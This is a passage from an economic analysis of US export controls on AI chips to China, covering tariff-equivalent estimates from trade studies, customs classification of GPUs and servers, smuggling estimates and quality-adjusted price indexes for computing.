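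The memory result shows that a tax can describe an export control poorly. The average price of Korean memory exports to China fell by 34.6 percent, while the quantity hardly changed. Kim and Cho conclude that Korean companies had switched to less advanced products. A rule that restricts only advanced chips gives companies a reason to switch, but a uniform percentage tax doesn't. The 8 percent therefore mostly reflects a decline in the quality of the memory chips China received.

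Kim and Cho estimate that Korean memory exports fell 32 percent after October 2022, close to Hayakawa's estimate of 31 percent. For September 2020, Kim and Cho found an increase of 33 percent, while Hayakawa found a fall of 39 percent. These results probably differ because Kim and Cho have data only on Korean exports, so a boom in Chinese demand for memory would raise their estimate, whereas Hayakawa compares Korea with other exporters that benefited from the same boom.

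### No fall before 2022

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, found no reduction in exports. They studied US exports of all kinds of controlled products to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021, before the controls on AI chips. Their main difficulty was that the US control list and the customs classification use unrelated codes. They matched the two by hand, with the help of a German government list, and with language models that measure how similar two product descriptions are. This produced six alternative lists of controlled products.

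On five of the six lists, exports of controlled products to China didn't change significantly relative to other exports, and on the sixth they rose slightly. When the comparison included only closely related products, exports of the controlled ones rose significantly on four lists.

One explanation is that the controls affected little trade. Deseatnicov and colleagues cite official figures showing that only 1.1 billion of the 153.8 billion dollars of US exports to China in 2022, or 0.72 percent, were shipped under a licence. That share doesn't include sales that companies gave up because they expected a refusal. Another explanation is that companies stopped selling controlled items but sold more of the uncontrolled ones in the same category, perhaps because customers feared that those would be controlled next.

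Company-level data can reveal effects that product totals hide. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares products covered by a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses with products the rule narrowly excluded. The Chinese companies affected "sharply reduced imports of controlled products". The study doesn't concern AI chips, but its result is a reason not to conclude that a control had no effect just because national totals didn't fall.

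Deseatnicov and colleagues also provide one of the few elasticities specific to US exports to China. During the trade war that began in 2018, each extra percentage point of Chinese tariff reduced these exports by about 2.9 percent. Using that elasticity instead of 5 changes the Joint Research Centre's tariff equivalents to 9 and 17 percent, and Hayakawa's for processors to 33 percent by quantity or 43 percent by value. However, the elasticity is an average for all goods, and the tariff effect was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences in what countries buy.

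### Why the results differ

The table applies the exact formula to the main results. A negative rate is a subsidy, and the last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval at an elasticity of 5.

| Result | Change in exports to China | Elasticity 0.76 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 5 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chips, PPML (Bonnet and colleagues) | −22% | 38% | 8% | 5% | 0% to 10% |
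| US chips, OLS (Bonnet and colleagues) | −36% | 80% | 16% | 9% | 2% to 17% |
| US processors, quantity (Hayakawa) | −56% | 199% | 32% | 18% | 11% to 26% |
| US processors, value (Hayakawa) | −64% | 286% | 41% | 23% | 15% to 31% |
| Taiwanese chips (Bonnet and colleagues) | −26% | 48% | 10% | 6% | 2% to 11% |
| Korean memory (Kim and Cho) | −32% | 66% | 14% | 8% | 4% to 12% |
| Taiwanese exports under the GPU code, value (Hayakawa) | +26% | −26% | −7% | −5% | −10% to 1% |

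Much of the gap between the two US studies comes from which products they count as controlled. Hayakawa's estimate of a 64 percent fall is for processors alone. The simple average across that study's four chip categories is a fall of about 43 percent, close to the 36 percent that Bonnet and colleagues found with the same estimator. At least six of their 11 chip codes must also cover products other than integrated circuits, from a list that includes diodes, transistors and solar cells, and there is little reason to expect the controls to have reduced trade in those.

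More detailed product codes help only a little. When Kim and Cho limited their analysis to products on the US control list, their estimate of the fall in Korean memory exports rose from 25 to 32 percent, but their estimate for all semiconductors shrank slightly. About 92 percent of Korea's semiconductor exports to China were in codes that match an entry on the list, so limiting the analysis excluded very little trade. They also found no Korean codes for the two entries that matter most here, which cover high-performance chips and the computers that contain them.

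The results also depend on the estimator. Hayakawa used OLS, as did Kim and Cho, so their results are more comparable with the Joint Research Centre's OLS estimate of 36 percent than with its preferred estimate of 22 percent. Hayakawa chose OLS because the available computers could not run PPML on all possible combinations of exporter, importer, product and month, which numbered more than 300 million. OLS needed only the 27 million combinations with some trade.

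The studies also cover different periods. Hayakawa's data end in September 2023, soon after US chip exports to China had begun to recover, while Bonnet and colleagues include almost another year. A longer period makes a temporary fall in trade look smaller, but it also allows more time for tighter rules to affect trade. The latest trade data in any of these studies are from August 2024, before the 2025 licence requirement for the H20 and before anyone was selling B300 servers in Shenzhen, so even accurate estimates for those years couldn't confirm or refute a price gap from November 2026.

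## What trade statistics record about AI chips and what they miss

Repeating the gravity studies with data up to November 2026 wouldn't be enough to measure the controls on AI chips. Nvidia's chips can go from Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States, so US export figures omit those shipments. Customs agencies also record most Nvidia chips as computers or computer parts, not as chips.

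### From a Taiwanese factory to a data centre

The GB300 NVL72 is a rack-sized AI server with 72 of Nvidia's GPUs. TSMC makes the GPUs in Taiwan. If a GPU crossed a border on its own, customs officers would record it under HS code 8542.31, which covers processors. But if TSMC delivers the GPU to a board maker elsewhere in Taiwan, no customs agency records the sale.

Once the chip is on a circuit board, its code depends on what else the board carries. A board with a GPU but no central processor (CPU) counts as a computer part, code 8473.30. The US Court of International Trade confirmed this in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), a case about an Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining board that uses the same chip design as the A100. A GB300 compute tray has four GPUs and two CPUs, so it comes under 8471.50, in the heading for computers. U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied that code in *The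 classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling on trays that a manufacturer ships from Taiwan to Mexico, where workers install 18 of them in a rack with cooling, power and networking. The finished rack enters the United States under the same code, and its country of origin is still Taiwan.

| Stage | Customs code | Countries that record it |
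|---|---|---|
| TSMC delivers a bare GPU to a Taiwanese board maker | 8542.31, if it crossed a border | None |
| The board maker exports a board with a GPU but no CPU | 8473.30 | Taiwan and the importing country |
| A manufacturer ships compute trays from Taiwan to Mexico | 8471.50 | Taiwan and Mexico |
| The finished rack goes from Mexico to the United States | 8471.50 | Mexico and the United States |
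| Another server goes from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia | 8471.50 | Taiwan and Malaysia |
| A smuggler sends that server on to China | 8471.50, on an honest declaration | China, and Malaysia if the exporter declares it |

The United States appears in only one of these rows, as an importer. BIS notes in its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022* that its export data leave out American goods that move from one foreign country to another. The omission is large. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025) reports that US chip exports to China and Hong Kong came to just over 11 billion dollars in 2023. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that China imported almost 18 billion dollars' worth of a single Nvidia chip, the H20, between its launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so US export figures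 probably include very little of that trade.

Licensed H200s are an exception, because the January 2026 testing rule makes each one a US import and then a US export. Recorded US exports to China could therefore rise even if Chinese companies received no more Nvidia chips than they did when the chips came directly from Taiwan.

The estimate depends as much on the choice of product codes as on the choice of country. For its 25 percent duty on the H200 and similar chips, the White House listed 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, which cover computers and their parts. Bonnet and colleagues take their chip codes primarily from headings 8541 and 8542, so their estimate of 4 to 7 percent probably reflects very little trade in Nvidia's AI hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a summary from a trade-data website, uses 8471.80 for servers, which leaves out the GB300 rack.

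Trade statistics for chips of all kinds leave out those that arrive inside other goods. Miller estimates that the United States uses about 156 billion dollars' worth of chips a year, makes 68 billion and imports only 40 billion as chips. The other 50 billion or so arrive inside phones, cars and computers. The share that arrives inside other goods is probably larger for AI chips, because so many buyers want complete servers. In September 2025, Taiwan's exports of electronic components were 26 percent higher than a year earlier, while exports in the category that includes graphics cards and servers were 87 percent higher, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

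### Dilution within a code

Even the right code covers much more than the controlled chips. Suppose China buys $100 million of goods under one code, including $20 million of controlled chips, and a ban ends all trade in those chips but leaves the rest unchanged. Trade under the code falls by 20 percent. At an elasticity of 5, that converts to a tax of 4 percent with the shortcut or 4.6 percent with the exact formula. Although the ban on the chips is complete, the estimate is low because the code also includes goods that face no barrier.

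The percentage fall in trade under the customs code equals the share of that trade subject to export controls multiplied by the percentage fall in controlled trade. A researcher who has only the code's total trade can't work out either the share or the fall in controlled trade. In every row of the next table, trade under the code falls by 20 percent.

| Controlled share of the code | Fall in controlled trade | Tariff equivalent for controlled chips, elasticity of 5 |
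|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 11% |
| 40% | 50% | 15% |
| 25% | 80% | 38% |
| 22% | 91% | 62% |
| 20% | 100% | No finite rate |

Small errors in the share matter most near the bottom of the table, where the control is nearly a ban. A share of 22 percent instead of 25 raises the rate from 38 to 62 percent.

The trade codes that cover AI chips are very broad. Global imports under one of them, 8542.31, were 304 billion dollars in 2023, according to OEC. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware was 38.9 billion dollars in the year to January 2024, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Even if all of that hardware had been imported under 8542.31, it would have made up less than 13 percent of the code's imports.

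Hayakawa acknowledges that this mixing biases estimates towards zero. For example, US officials refused licences for products that support 5G telecoms equipment but approved licences for those that support 4G, and the trade data don't separate the two.

Permitted chips reduce the measured effect further if they share a code with the banned ones. In the example, suppose buyers spend 15 of the 20 million dollars on permitted chips instead. Trade under the code then falls by only 5 percent, and the tariff equivalent is 1 percent. If they spend 25 million on permitted chips, because they need more of the weaker chips or because demand is growing, trade rises by 5 percent and the formula gives a subsidy of 1 percent. Hayakawa explained the rise in Taiwanese exports under the GPU code this way. The permitted A800 and H800 were close substitutes for the A100 and H100, with roughly the same arithmetic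 performance, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

### Why average prices can fall

Customs records rarely include the price of a particular chip, so researchers divide the value of trade by the number of items or kilograms to get a unit value.

Suppose a country imports 20 advanced chips at 30,000 dollars each and 80 simple ones at 1,000 dollars each. The unit value is 6,800 dollars. An export control then cuts imports of advanced chips to two and triples their price to 90,000 dollars, but doesn't affect simple chips. The unit value falls by 53 percent to about 3,170 dollars, although no chip has become cheaper. A price index that kept the original quantities would rise by 176 percent.

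The unit value would hardly change if five or six advanced chips got through instead of two. Hayakawa's finding of stable processor prices after October 2022 therefore doesn't prove that American companies kept selling the same products. A higher price for the best chips could have offset a shift towards weaker ones.

Older research on trade barriers found the opposite change in quality, with minimum quality standards and voluntary export limits leading companies to ship better products. Hayakawa suggests that the US controls work like a maximum quality standard, since companies can keep selling chips that fall below the limit.

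Unit values also depend on how manufacturers assemble servers. Under subheading 8471.50, one item can be a compute tray with four GPUs or a rack with 72. A manufacturer that switches from trays to racks increases the value per item at least 18-fold, even if chip prices stay the same. The value per kilogram would probably fall, because a rack includes metal, power equipment and coolant that are worth much less per kilogram than GPUs.

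### Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia

Hong Kong keeps its own customs records, so a chip that goes from Taiwan to Hong Kong and on to Shenzhen is counted as an export twice. Hayakawa found that over 90 percent of Hong Kong's re-exports of American goods went to China, and therefore treated Hong Kong and China as one destination, as did Bonnet and colleagues. Combining them no longer works well for the H200. About 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in early November, and a combined figure would count them as Chinese imports even though Beijing had not let them into the mainland.

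The main difficulty in Singapore and Malaysia is diversion, in which a buyer declares one destination and sends the goods to another. US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, on 1 October 2026. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on verifying where chips end up, the indictment alleges that false paperwork about the final users helped send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through the two countries.

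Taiwanese records show the first part of such routes. Malaysia bought 6.45 billion dollars' worth of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025, more than the 4.88 billion for all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The increase isn't proof of diversion, because Malaysia has its own data centres and server factories. Supermicro's plant in Johor alone can make 5,000 server racks a month (TrendForce, 2025).

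Comparing two countries' records of the same trade gives a better test. In 2004 Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The Chinese records were missing more trade in products with higher import taxes, which suggested that importers were hiding or mislabelling goods. Each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3 percent more evasion.

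For AI chips, the missing records should be mostly on the exporting side. A smuggler in Malaysia has a reason to hide a shipment from local officials. The importer in China has less reason to hide it, because selling the chips is legal there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

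Lawful trade could explain part of the gap. Importing countries usually record a product's country of origin, while exporting countries record the destination on the declaration. If a dealer in Singapore buys a Malaysian server with permitted chips and resells it in China, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Import values also usually include freight, though that would add only a few percent. But the comparison can't detect a smuggled server that Chinese customs recorded as something else.

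### How many chips get through

The main estimates of smuggling rely on court cases and reports from the grey market instead of customs data. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate the total through the end of 2025. It measured the chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.

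For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the alleged cases of diversion, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undiscovered cases. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of all diversion, with a median of 25 percent. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

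The second estimate, calculated by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, was 700,000 (interval 230,000 to 2.3 million). Combining the two estimates gave 660,000 (interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), with the central figure equal to about a third of China's total AI computing power.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the alleged total, and both are uncertain. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the rest went.

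The estimates also aren't independent. An analyst at ChinaTalk, who put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's second method builds on the think tank's model. The similar results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

The gap in the Malaysian records accounts for only part of these totals. At about 31,000 dollars per chip, the average in the Supermicro case, a gap of 3.2 billion dollars would be about 100,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 for 2024 and 2025. Other routes may explain some of the difference. According to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), the unnamed intermediary in the Supermicro case is a company in Bangkok.

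Smuggling makes official figures overstate how much trade the controls removed. Suppose recorded trade in a chip falls to zero but smugglers deliver 30 percent of the former volume. The real fall is 70 percent, equivalent to a 27 percent tax at an elasticity of 5, but the recorded fall is 100 percent, which no finite tax would produce. This error is in the opposite direction to dilution, so the published rates aren't necessarily a lower limit.

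### Separating US policy from other causes

Even complete trade records wouldn't show why trade changed. One common cause is stockpiling. Suppose a company that normally buys 10 servers a month buys 14 a month in the quarter before a new rule, 6 a month in the quarter after, and then 10 a month again. The rule hasn't reduced its total purchases, but comparing the two quarters shows a fall of 57 percent, equivalent to a tax of 18 percent at an elasticity of 5. Studying a longer period reduces this error, unless another rule follows soon afterwards, as has happened repeatedly with the chip controls.

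The October 2022 rules also came during a slump in chip demand. Working from home had increased demand in late 2020 and 2021, but it dropped sharply in 2022, according to Hayakawa. Such a slump can reduce exports to China more than exports elsewhere, because chips mainly go to countries that assemble electronics, as Miller explains. If Americans buy fewer phones, Chinese factories import fewer chips. A study that compares US exports to China only with US exports to other countries would attribute the larger drop in exports to China to the controls.

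Since the middle of 2025, the largest complication has been China's own import restrictions. The United States allowed H20 sales again that summer, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. H20 trade could therefore have stayed low, first because of US controls and then because of Chinese restrictions. Researchers could attribute the fall between April and July to the US controls, but three months is a short time, and stockpiles or delayed deliveries could distort the result.

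Washington eased its ban on the H200 in January 2026, but mainland China's imports hardly rose because Chinese limits had taken the ban's place. A before-and-after comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that the US ban had made little difference.

The use of domestic chips is even harder to attribute to export controls. Fadilpasic reports that the Chinese AI company Zhipu opened a one-gigawatt data centre without any Nvidia chips. Zhipu may have chosen Chinese chips because of US controls, because of pressure from Beijing or because the chips had become good enough, and import figures would be the same in each case.

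### What finer data would fix

The ten-digit codes in the US tariff schedule still mix AI chips with other products. In the Atlas Power case, the court listed modules for rendering images, modules for speeding up graphics, and unfinished logic boards under 8473.30.1180. U.S. Customs and Border Protection put an AI accelerator from the start-up SambaNova under a different code, 8473.30.5100, in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022). Parts of the government can also disagree about classification. Customs had accepted 8473.30.1180 for the Atlas Power boards, but government lawyers argued in court for a code in the heading for miscellaneous electrical machines.

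The 25 percent duty of January 2026 created a more useful category, heading 9903.79.01, under which importers who owe the duty must declare their chips. It should mainly contain H200s and AMD MI325Xs on their way to other countries. Monthly figures for this heading would let researchers count licensed H200s as they pass through the United States, but would not cover the B300.

Records of individual shipments often name the product, which solves the problem of dilution, and they can also reveal routes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records. Such counts miss shipments when smugglers falsify the description or destination.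 Checks after delivery would catch more of these, and the US government has asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

Licence data would show which chips Chinese companies tried to buy and which sales BIS refused. Refusals are direct evidence of demand that the controls blocked, and customs data contain nothing comparable. But companies don't apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, and the H200 approvals show that a licence may reveal little about deliveries.

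Nvidia's revenue by destination would include chips shipped directly from Taiwan to customers, which US export figures omit, but each country's share depends on how Nvidia defines a destination. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore because it billed customers there, although shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Revenue by shipping address would correct this, but a server shipped to Malaysia and later smuggled out would still count as a Malaysian sale. Sales records also can't show how many B300s Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

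## From the price of a chip to the price of computing

Chinese AI companies want B300s for computing, and other hardware can do much of the same work. A company can use the weaker Nvidia chips that the US government permits, buy Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend line, or rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. It ultimately cares about the price of effective compute, which is usable computing work after allowing for differences in chip speed, memory, networking and software. As long as some of the alternatives have risen in price by less than the B300, the denial wedge on effective compute is smaller than the wedge on the B300. The difference depends on how good the alternatives are and how many of them companies can get.

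### What counts as a unit of computing

Economists compare unlike products by their quality-adjusted price, which is the price divided by the amount of useful work the product does. Suppose one chip costs 100 dollars and does ten units of work an hour, while another costs 60 dollars and does three. The second chip has a lower price but a higher quality-adjusted price, at 20 dollars per unit of hourly work instead of 10.

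The most common measure of an AI chip is peak arithmetic, the number of calculations it can do per second in ideal conditions. Another is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip's memory and its processor. A language model needs both to answer a question. In the first stage, called prefill, it processes the whole question at once, which mainly takes arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it produces the answer piece by piece. The chip has to read the model from memory again for each piece, so bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode.

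Epoch AI compared the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to release in the last quarter of 2026. The 950DT had no authoritative price, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000, against about $40,000 for a B300. The B300 does arithmetic 6.75 times as fast at twice the price, or about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But its memory bandwidth is only twice as high, so the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

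The next table adds the H200. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 330,000 dollars on the Chinese grey market around the start of 2026, 50 percent more than Nvidia's own price for China, according to *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (Tom's Hardware). Nvidia's price was therefore about 220,000 dollars. The table measures arithmetic by the processing score in the US export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The last two columns show how much more a unit of computing costs than it does with a B300 server at the US price of 550,000 dollars. For the Ascend, these columns compare bare chips at Epoch AI's prices.

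| Option | Price per chip | Processing score | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Extra cost per unit of arithmetic | Extra cost per unit of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 in a US server | $68,750 | 54,000 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| B300 in a smuggled server at $3m | $375,000 | 54,000 | 8 | 445% | 445% |
| H200 in a server, Nvidia's price for China | $27,500 | About 16,000 | 4.8 | 35% | −33% |
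| H200 in a server, grey market | $41,250 | About 16,000 | 4.8 | About 100% | 0% |
| Ascend 950DT, chip only | $20,000 (assumed) | 8,000 | 4 | 238% | 0% |

The Ascend costs far more than a grey-market H200 per unit of arithmetic, but the two cost the same per unit of bandwidth. An H200 at Nvidia's price is a third cheaper per unit of bandwidth than a B300 in the United States. The smuggled B300 has only recently become the most expensive option on both measures. In April, when a B300 server cost about 1 million dollars in China, the extra cost was 82 percent, well below the Ascend's 238 percent for arithmetic. The H200 prices are also out of date. A university procurement notice in October listed H200 cards at about 65,000 dollars each, nearly 60 percent more than the earlier grey-market price per chip for a complete server.

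Chips run faster when they calculate less precisely, so even peak arithmetic speed isn't a single measure. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR, a version with slower memory, between the H100 and the H200. The disagreement may come from precision. The 950 does about as many 4-bit calculations per second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, but only half as many at 8 bits. The H100 has no native 4-bit mode, so comparing each chip at its fastest makes the 950 look better than comparing both at 8 bits. The B300's score in the table also comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Training usually needs higher precision, at which the B300's lead over the Ascend is smaller.

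### Software, power and supply

A company that trains a model pays for the work its chips deliver, which is their peak arithmetic multiplied by the share of it that the software uses. Epoch AI expects this share to be higher for Nvidia's chips because their software is more mature, but it doesn't give a figure. At the prices in the table, an Ascend costs 3.4 times as much per unit of peak arithmetic as a US B300, and a smuggled B300 costs 5.45 times as much. The smuggled chip is therefore cheaper for training only if the Ascend's share is less than about 62 percent of the B300's. If the B300 ran at 40 percent of its peak, for example, the Ascend would have to run below 25 percent of its own. That is possible for a company whose engineers have only worked with Nvidia's software.

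Adapting the software also has a one-time cost that doesn't depend on the number of chips. If a company spends 10 million dollars rewriting its code, that adds 10,000 dollars per chip if it buys 1,000 Ascends, but only 100 dollars per chip if it buys 100,000. Switching may therefore be worthwhile for a large buyer like Alibaba but not for a start-up.

Electricity matters less than the other differences in the table. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its older Ascend chips, delivers about 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems, according to Tom's Hardware. An Nvidia rack of that generation delivers about 180 petaflops, so Huawei's system uses roughly 2.4 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. If a B300 server draws 14 kilowatts around the clock and electricity costs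 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity bill over four years is about 39,000 dollars. Doing the same work on hardware that needs 2.4 times the power would add about 55,000 dollars, or 10 percent of the server's US price, which would matter in a competitive market.

Supply is the bigger problem with treating the Ascend's price as the price of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with about as much total computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, whose bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, and about 320,000 are 950DTs. The main cause of the limited supply is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the US controls also restrict. If Huawei sells out at $20,000, a company that wants one more chip can't get it at that price, and the virtual price of a 950DT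 is higher than the official one.

### The cost of losing a variety

Quality-adjusted prices work best when buyers pick whichever option is cheapest per unit. But most large companies use several kinds of chip at once because each suits different work. Economists account for this with a price index that tracks the cost of getting a given amount of work from the best mix of options. In 1994, Robert Feenstra showed how to calculate the change in such an index when a product disappears, without measuring the product's quality.

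The method assumes that buyers switch between any two options with the same elasticity of substitution, here called k. The price index is then:

index = (a₁ × p₁^(1 − k) + a₂ × p₂^(1 − k) + …)^(1 ÷ (1 − k))

Each p is the price of an option, and each a stands for its quality. An option's share of spending equals its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. If a ban removes a chip with a share s, the sum falls to 1 − s of its former size, and the index rises by a factor of:

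(1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (k − 1))

The a's drop out because the spending share already reflects quality. If companies spent 80 percent of their budget on a chip when they were free to choose, it must have been much better value than the alternatives.

A lower k means the lost chip is harder to replace. With s at 0.8, the price of computing rises by 50 percent if k is 5, 124 percent if k is 3 and 400 percent if k is 2.

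Smuggling means that the chip hasn't disappeared. If the price of the banned chip is multiplied by m instead of the chip disappearing, its term in the sum shrinks but doesn't vanish, and the index rises by a factor of:

(1 − s + s × m^(1 − k))^(−1 ÷ (k − 1))

If a server costs 3 million dollars instead of 550,000, m is 5.45. With k at 3, the price of computing then rises by about 110 percent, a quarter of the 445 percent price gap on the chip.

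| k | Share 50%, chip gone | Share 50%, chip at 5.45 times the price | Share 80%, chip gone | Share 80%, chip at 5.45 times the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 69% | 400% | 188% |
| 3 | 41% | 39% | 124% | 110% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% | 50% | 49% |

Smuggling at these prices hardly helps when k is 5, because buyers have moved almost entirely to other chips. When k is 2, it cuts the cost of the ban by almost a third for a chip with a 50 percent share and by more than half for one with an 80 percent share. Smuggling helped Chinese companies much more when it was cheap. With k at 3 and a share of 80 percent, the late-2025 price gap of 14 percent would have raised the price of computing by only 11 percent.

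These results depend on the alternatives keeping their old prices. But banned buyers compete with everyone else in China for H200s, older Nvidia chips and Ascends, and prices for some of them have risen sharply. With k at 3, losing a chip with an 80 percent share would raise the index by 235 percent if the alternatives became 50 percent more expensive, compared with 124 percent if their prices didn't change.

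New products work in the other direction. Feenstra's full formula also allows for products that buyers didn't have before. If these take a share n of later spending, the index changes by a factor of:

((1 − n) ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (k − 1))

Tom's Hardware reports that TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. If that half consisted entirely of new products, then with k at 3 the rise would be 58 percent instead of 124 percent.

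Not all of that can be credited to substitution, though. The denial wedge compares today's cost with what it would be today without the controls, not with the cost before 2022. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have developed and sold new chips, though more slowly. Beijing has also pushed companies towards domestic chips, for example by banning foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Spending that follows an order from Beijing doesn't show that buyers found the Ascend good value.

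### Clusters, training and inference

The price index treats chips as substitutes. Within a single training run they are closer to complements, because thousands of them work on the same model and must keep exchanging results. In a simple set-up, each chip gets an equal slice of the work and all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose a company has 90 fast chips and adds ten that are a third as fast. With equal slices, the cluster now does the work of about 33 fast chips. Dividing the work more cleverly could raise that to 93 at best, but it takes extra engineering.

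Companies therefore tend to keep different chips in separate clusters, and a small number of smuggled servers is of limited use for training a large model. The price of one B300 server in Shenzhen is a poor guide to what a company would pay for the 1,250 it needs to build a cluster of 10,000 chips. It might pay more per server to get all 1,250, or find that nobody can supply that many at any price.

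Communication between chips also affects how many weaker chips it takes to replace a strong one. Epoch AI notes that frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, and that processors spend more time waiting for data as the number of chips grows. If one B300 matches 6.75 Ascends by specifications, replacing it takes more than 6.75 whenever the larger cluster loses more time waiting. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips directly. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack, and Epoch AI considers this arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

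Inference, which means running a finished model for users, demands less of the hardware than training does. A company can answer one customer's question on an Ascend and the next on an H200, because the two clusters don't have to communicate. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips are starting to compete for inference but aren't good enough for training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* likewise argues that training a frontier model and serving an existing one require different kinds of computing power, so totals that combine the two can mislead.

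A single index hides this difference. Suppose half of a company's computing budget goes to inference, where banned chips had a 50 percent share and k is 5, and half to training, where they had an 80 percent share and k is 2. If smuggled chips cost 5.45 times the old price, inference becomes 19 percent more expensive and training 188 percent. The average increase is 104 percent, which is far from both figures. The company would also move money from training to inference, so the controls would change what kind of AI work it does as well as how much.

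Training on weaker chips is possible, however. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) showed that Tencent had trained a large language model, Hunyuan-Large, on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could then legally sell in China. The H20 had 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in the usual version of the H100. More memory per chip lets a company split a model across fewer chips, which reduces the time the chips spend communicating. A buyer who compared only arithmetic speed would have undervalued the H20 for training. The case doesn't show how much more Tencent spent than it would have with H100s.

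### Large and small buyers

The options in the table aren't open to everyone. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), only ten Chinese companies may buy H200s, and licences reportedly limit each to 75,000 chips. A start-up might rent some of that capacity from a licensed company, but the licence terms in the Federal Register (2026) require buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

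Large companies have also had much better access to data centres abroad. In early 2026 ByteDance arranged to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth 2.5 billion dollars, through the Malaysian company Aolani Cloud, according to The Daily Perspective's *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026). That is about 69,000 dollars per chip, almost the same as a B300 in a US server. The hardware carried no smuggling premium, though this figure is not the rent ByteDance pays. A start-up that bought a server in Shenzhen that autumn paid several times as much per chip.

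Weighting buyers by their spending can therefore give a much lower wedge than a grey-market quote. If large companies account for 90 percent of spending on computing and face a wedge of 20 percent, while everyone else faces 400 percent, the weighted average is 58 percent. The 20 percent wedge is more informative for assessing a policy aimed at the strongest Chinese developers, while the 400 percent wedge is more informative for assessing the policy's effect on new competitors in China.

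### Renting before and after November 2026

US rules long treated renting chips abroad differently from owning them. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese company. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips accessed remotely in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

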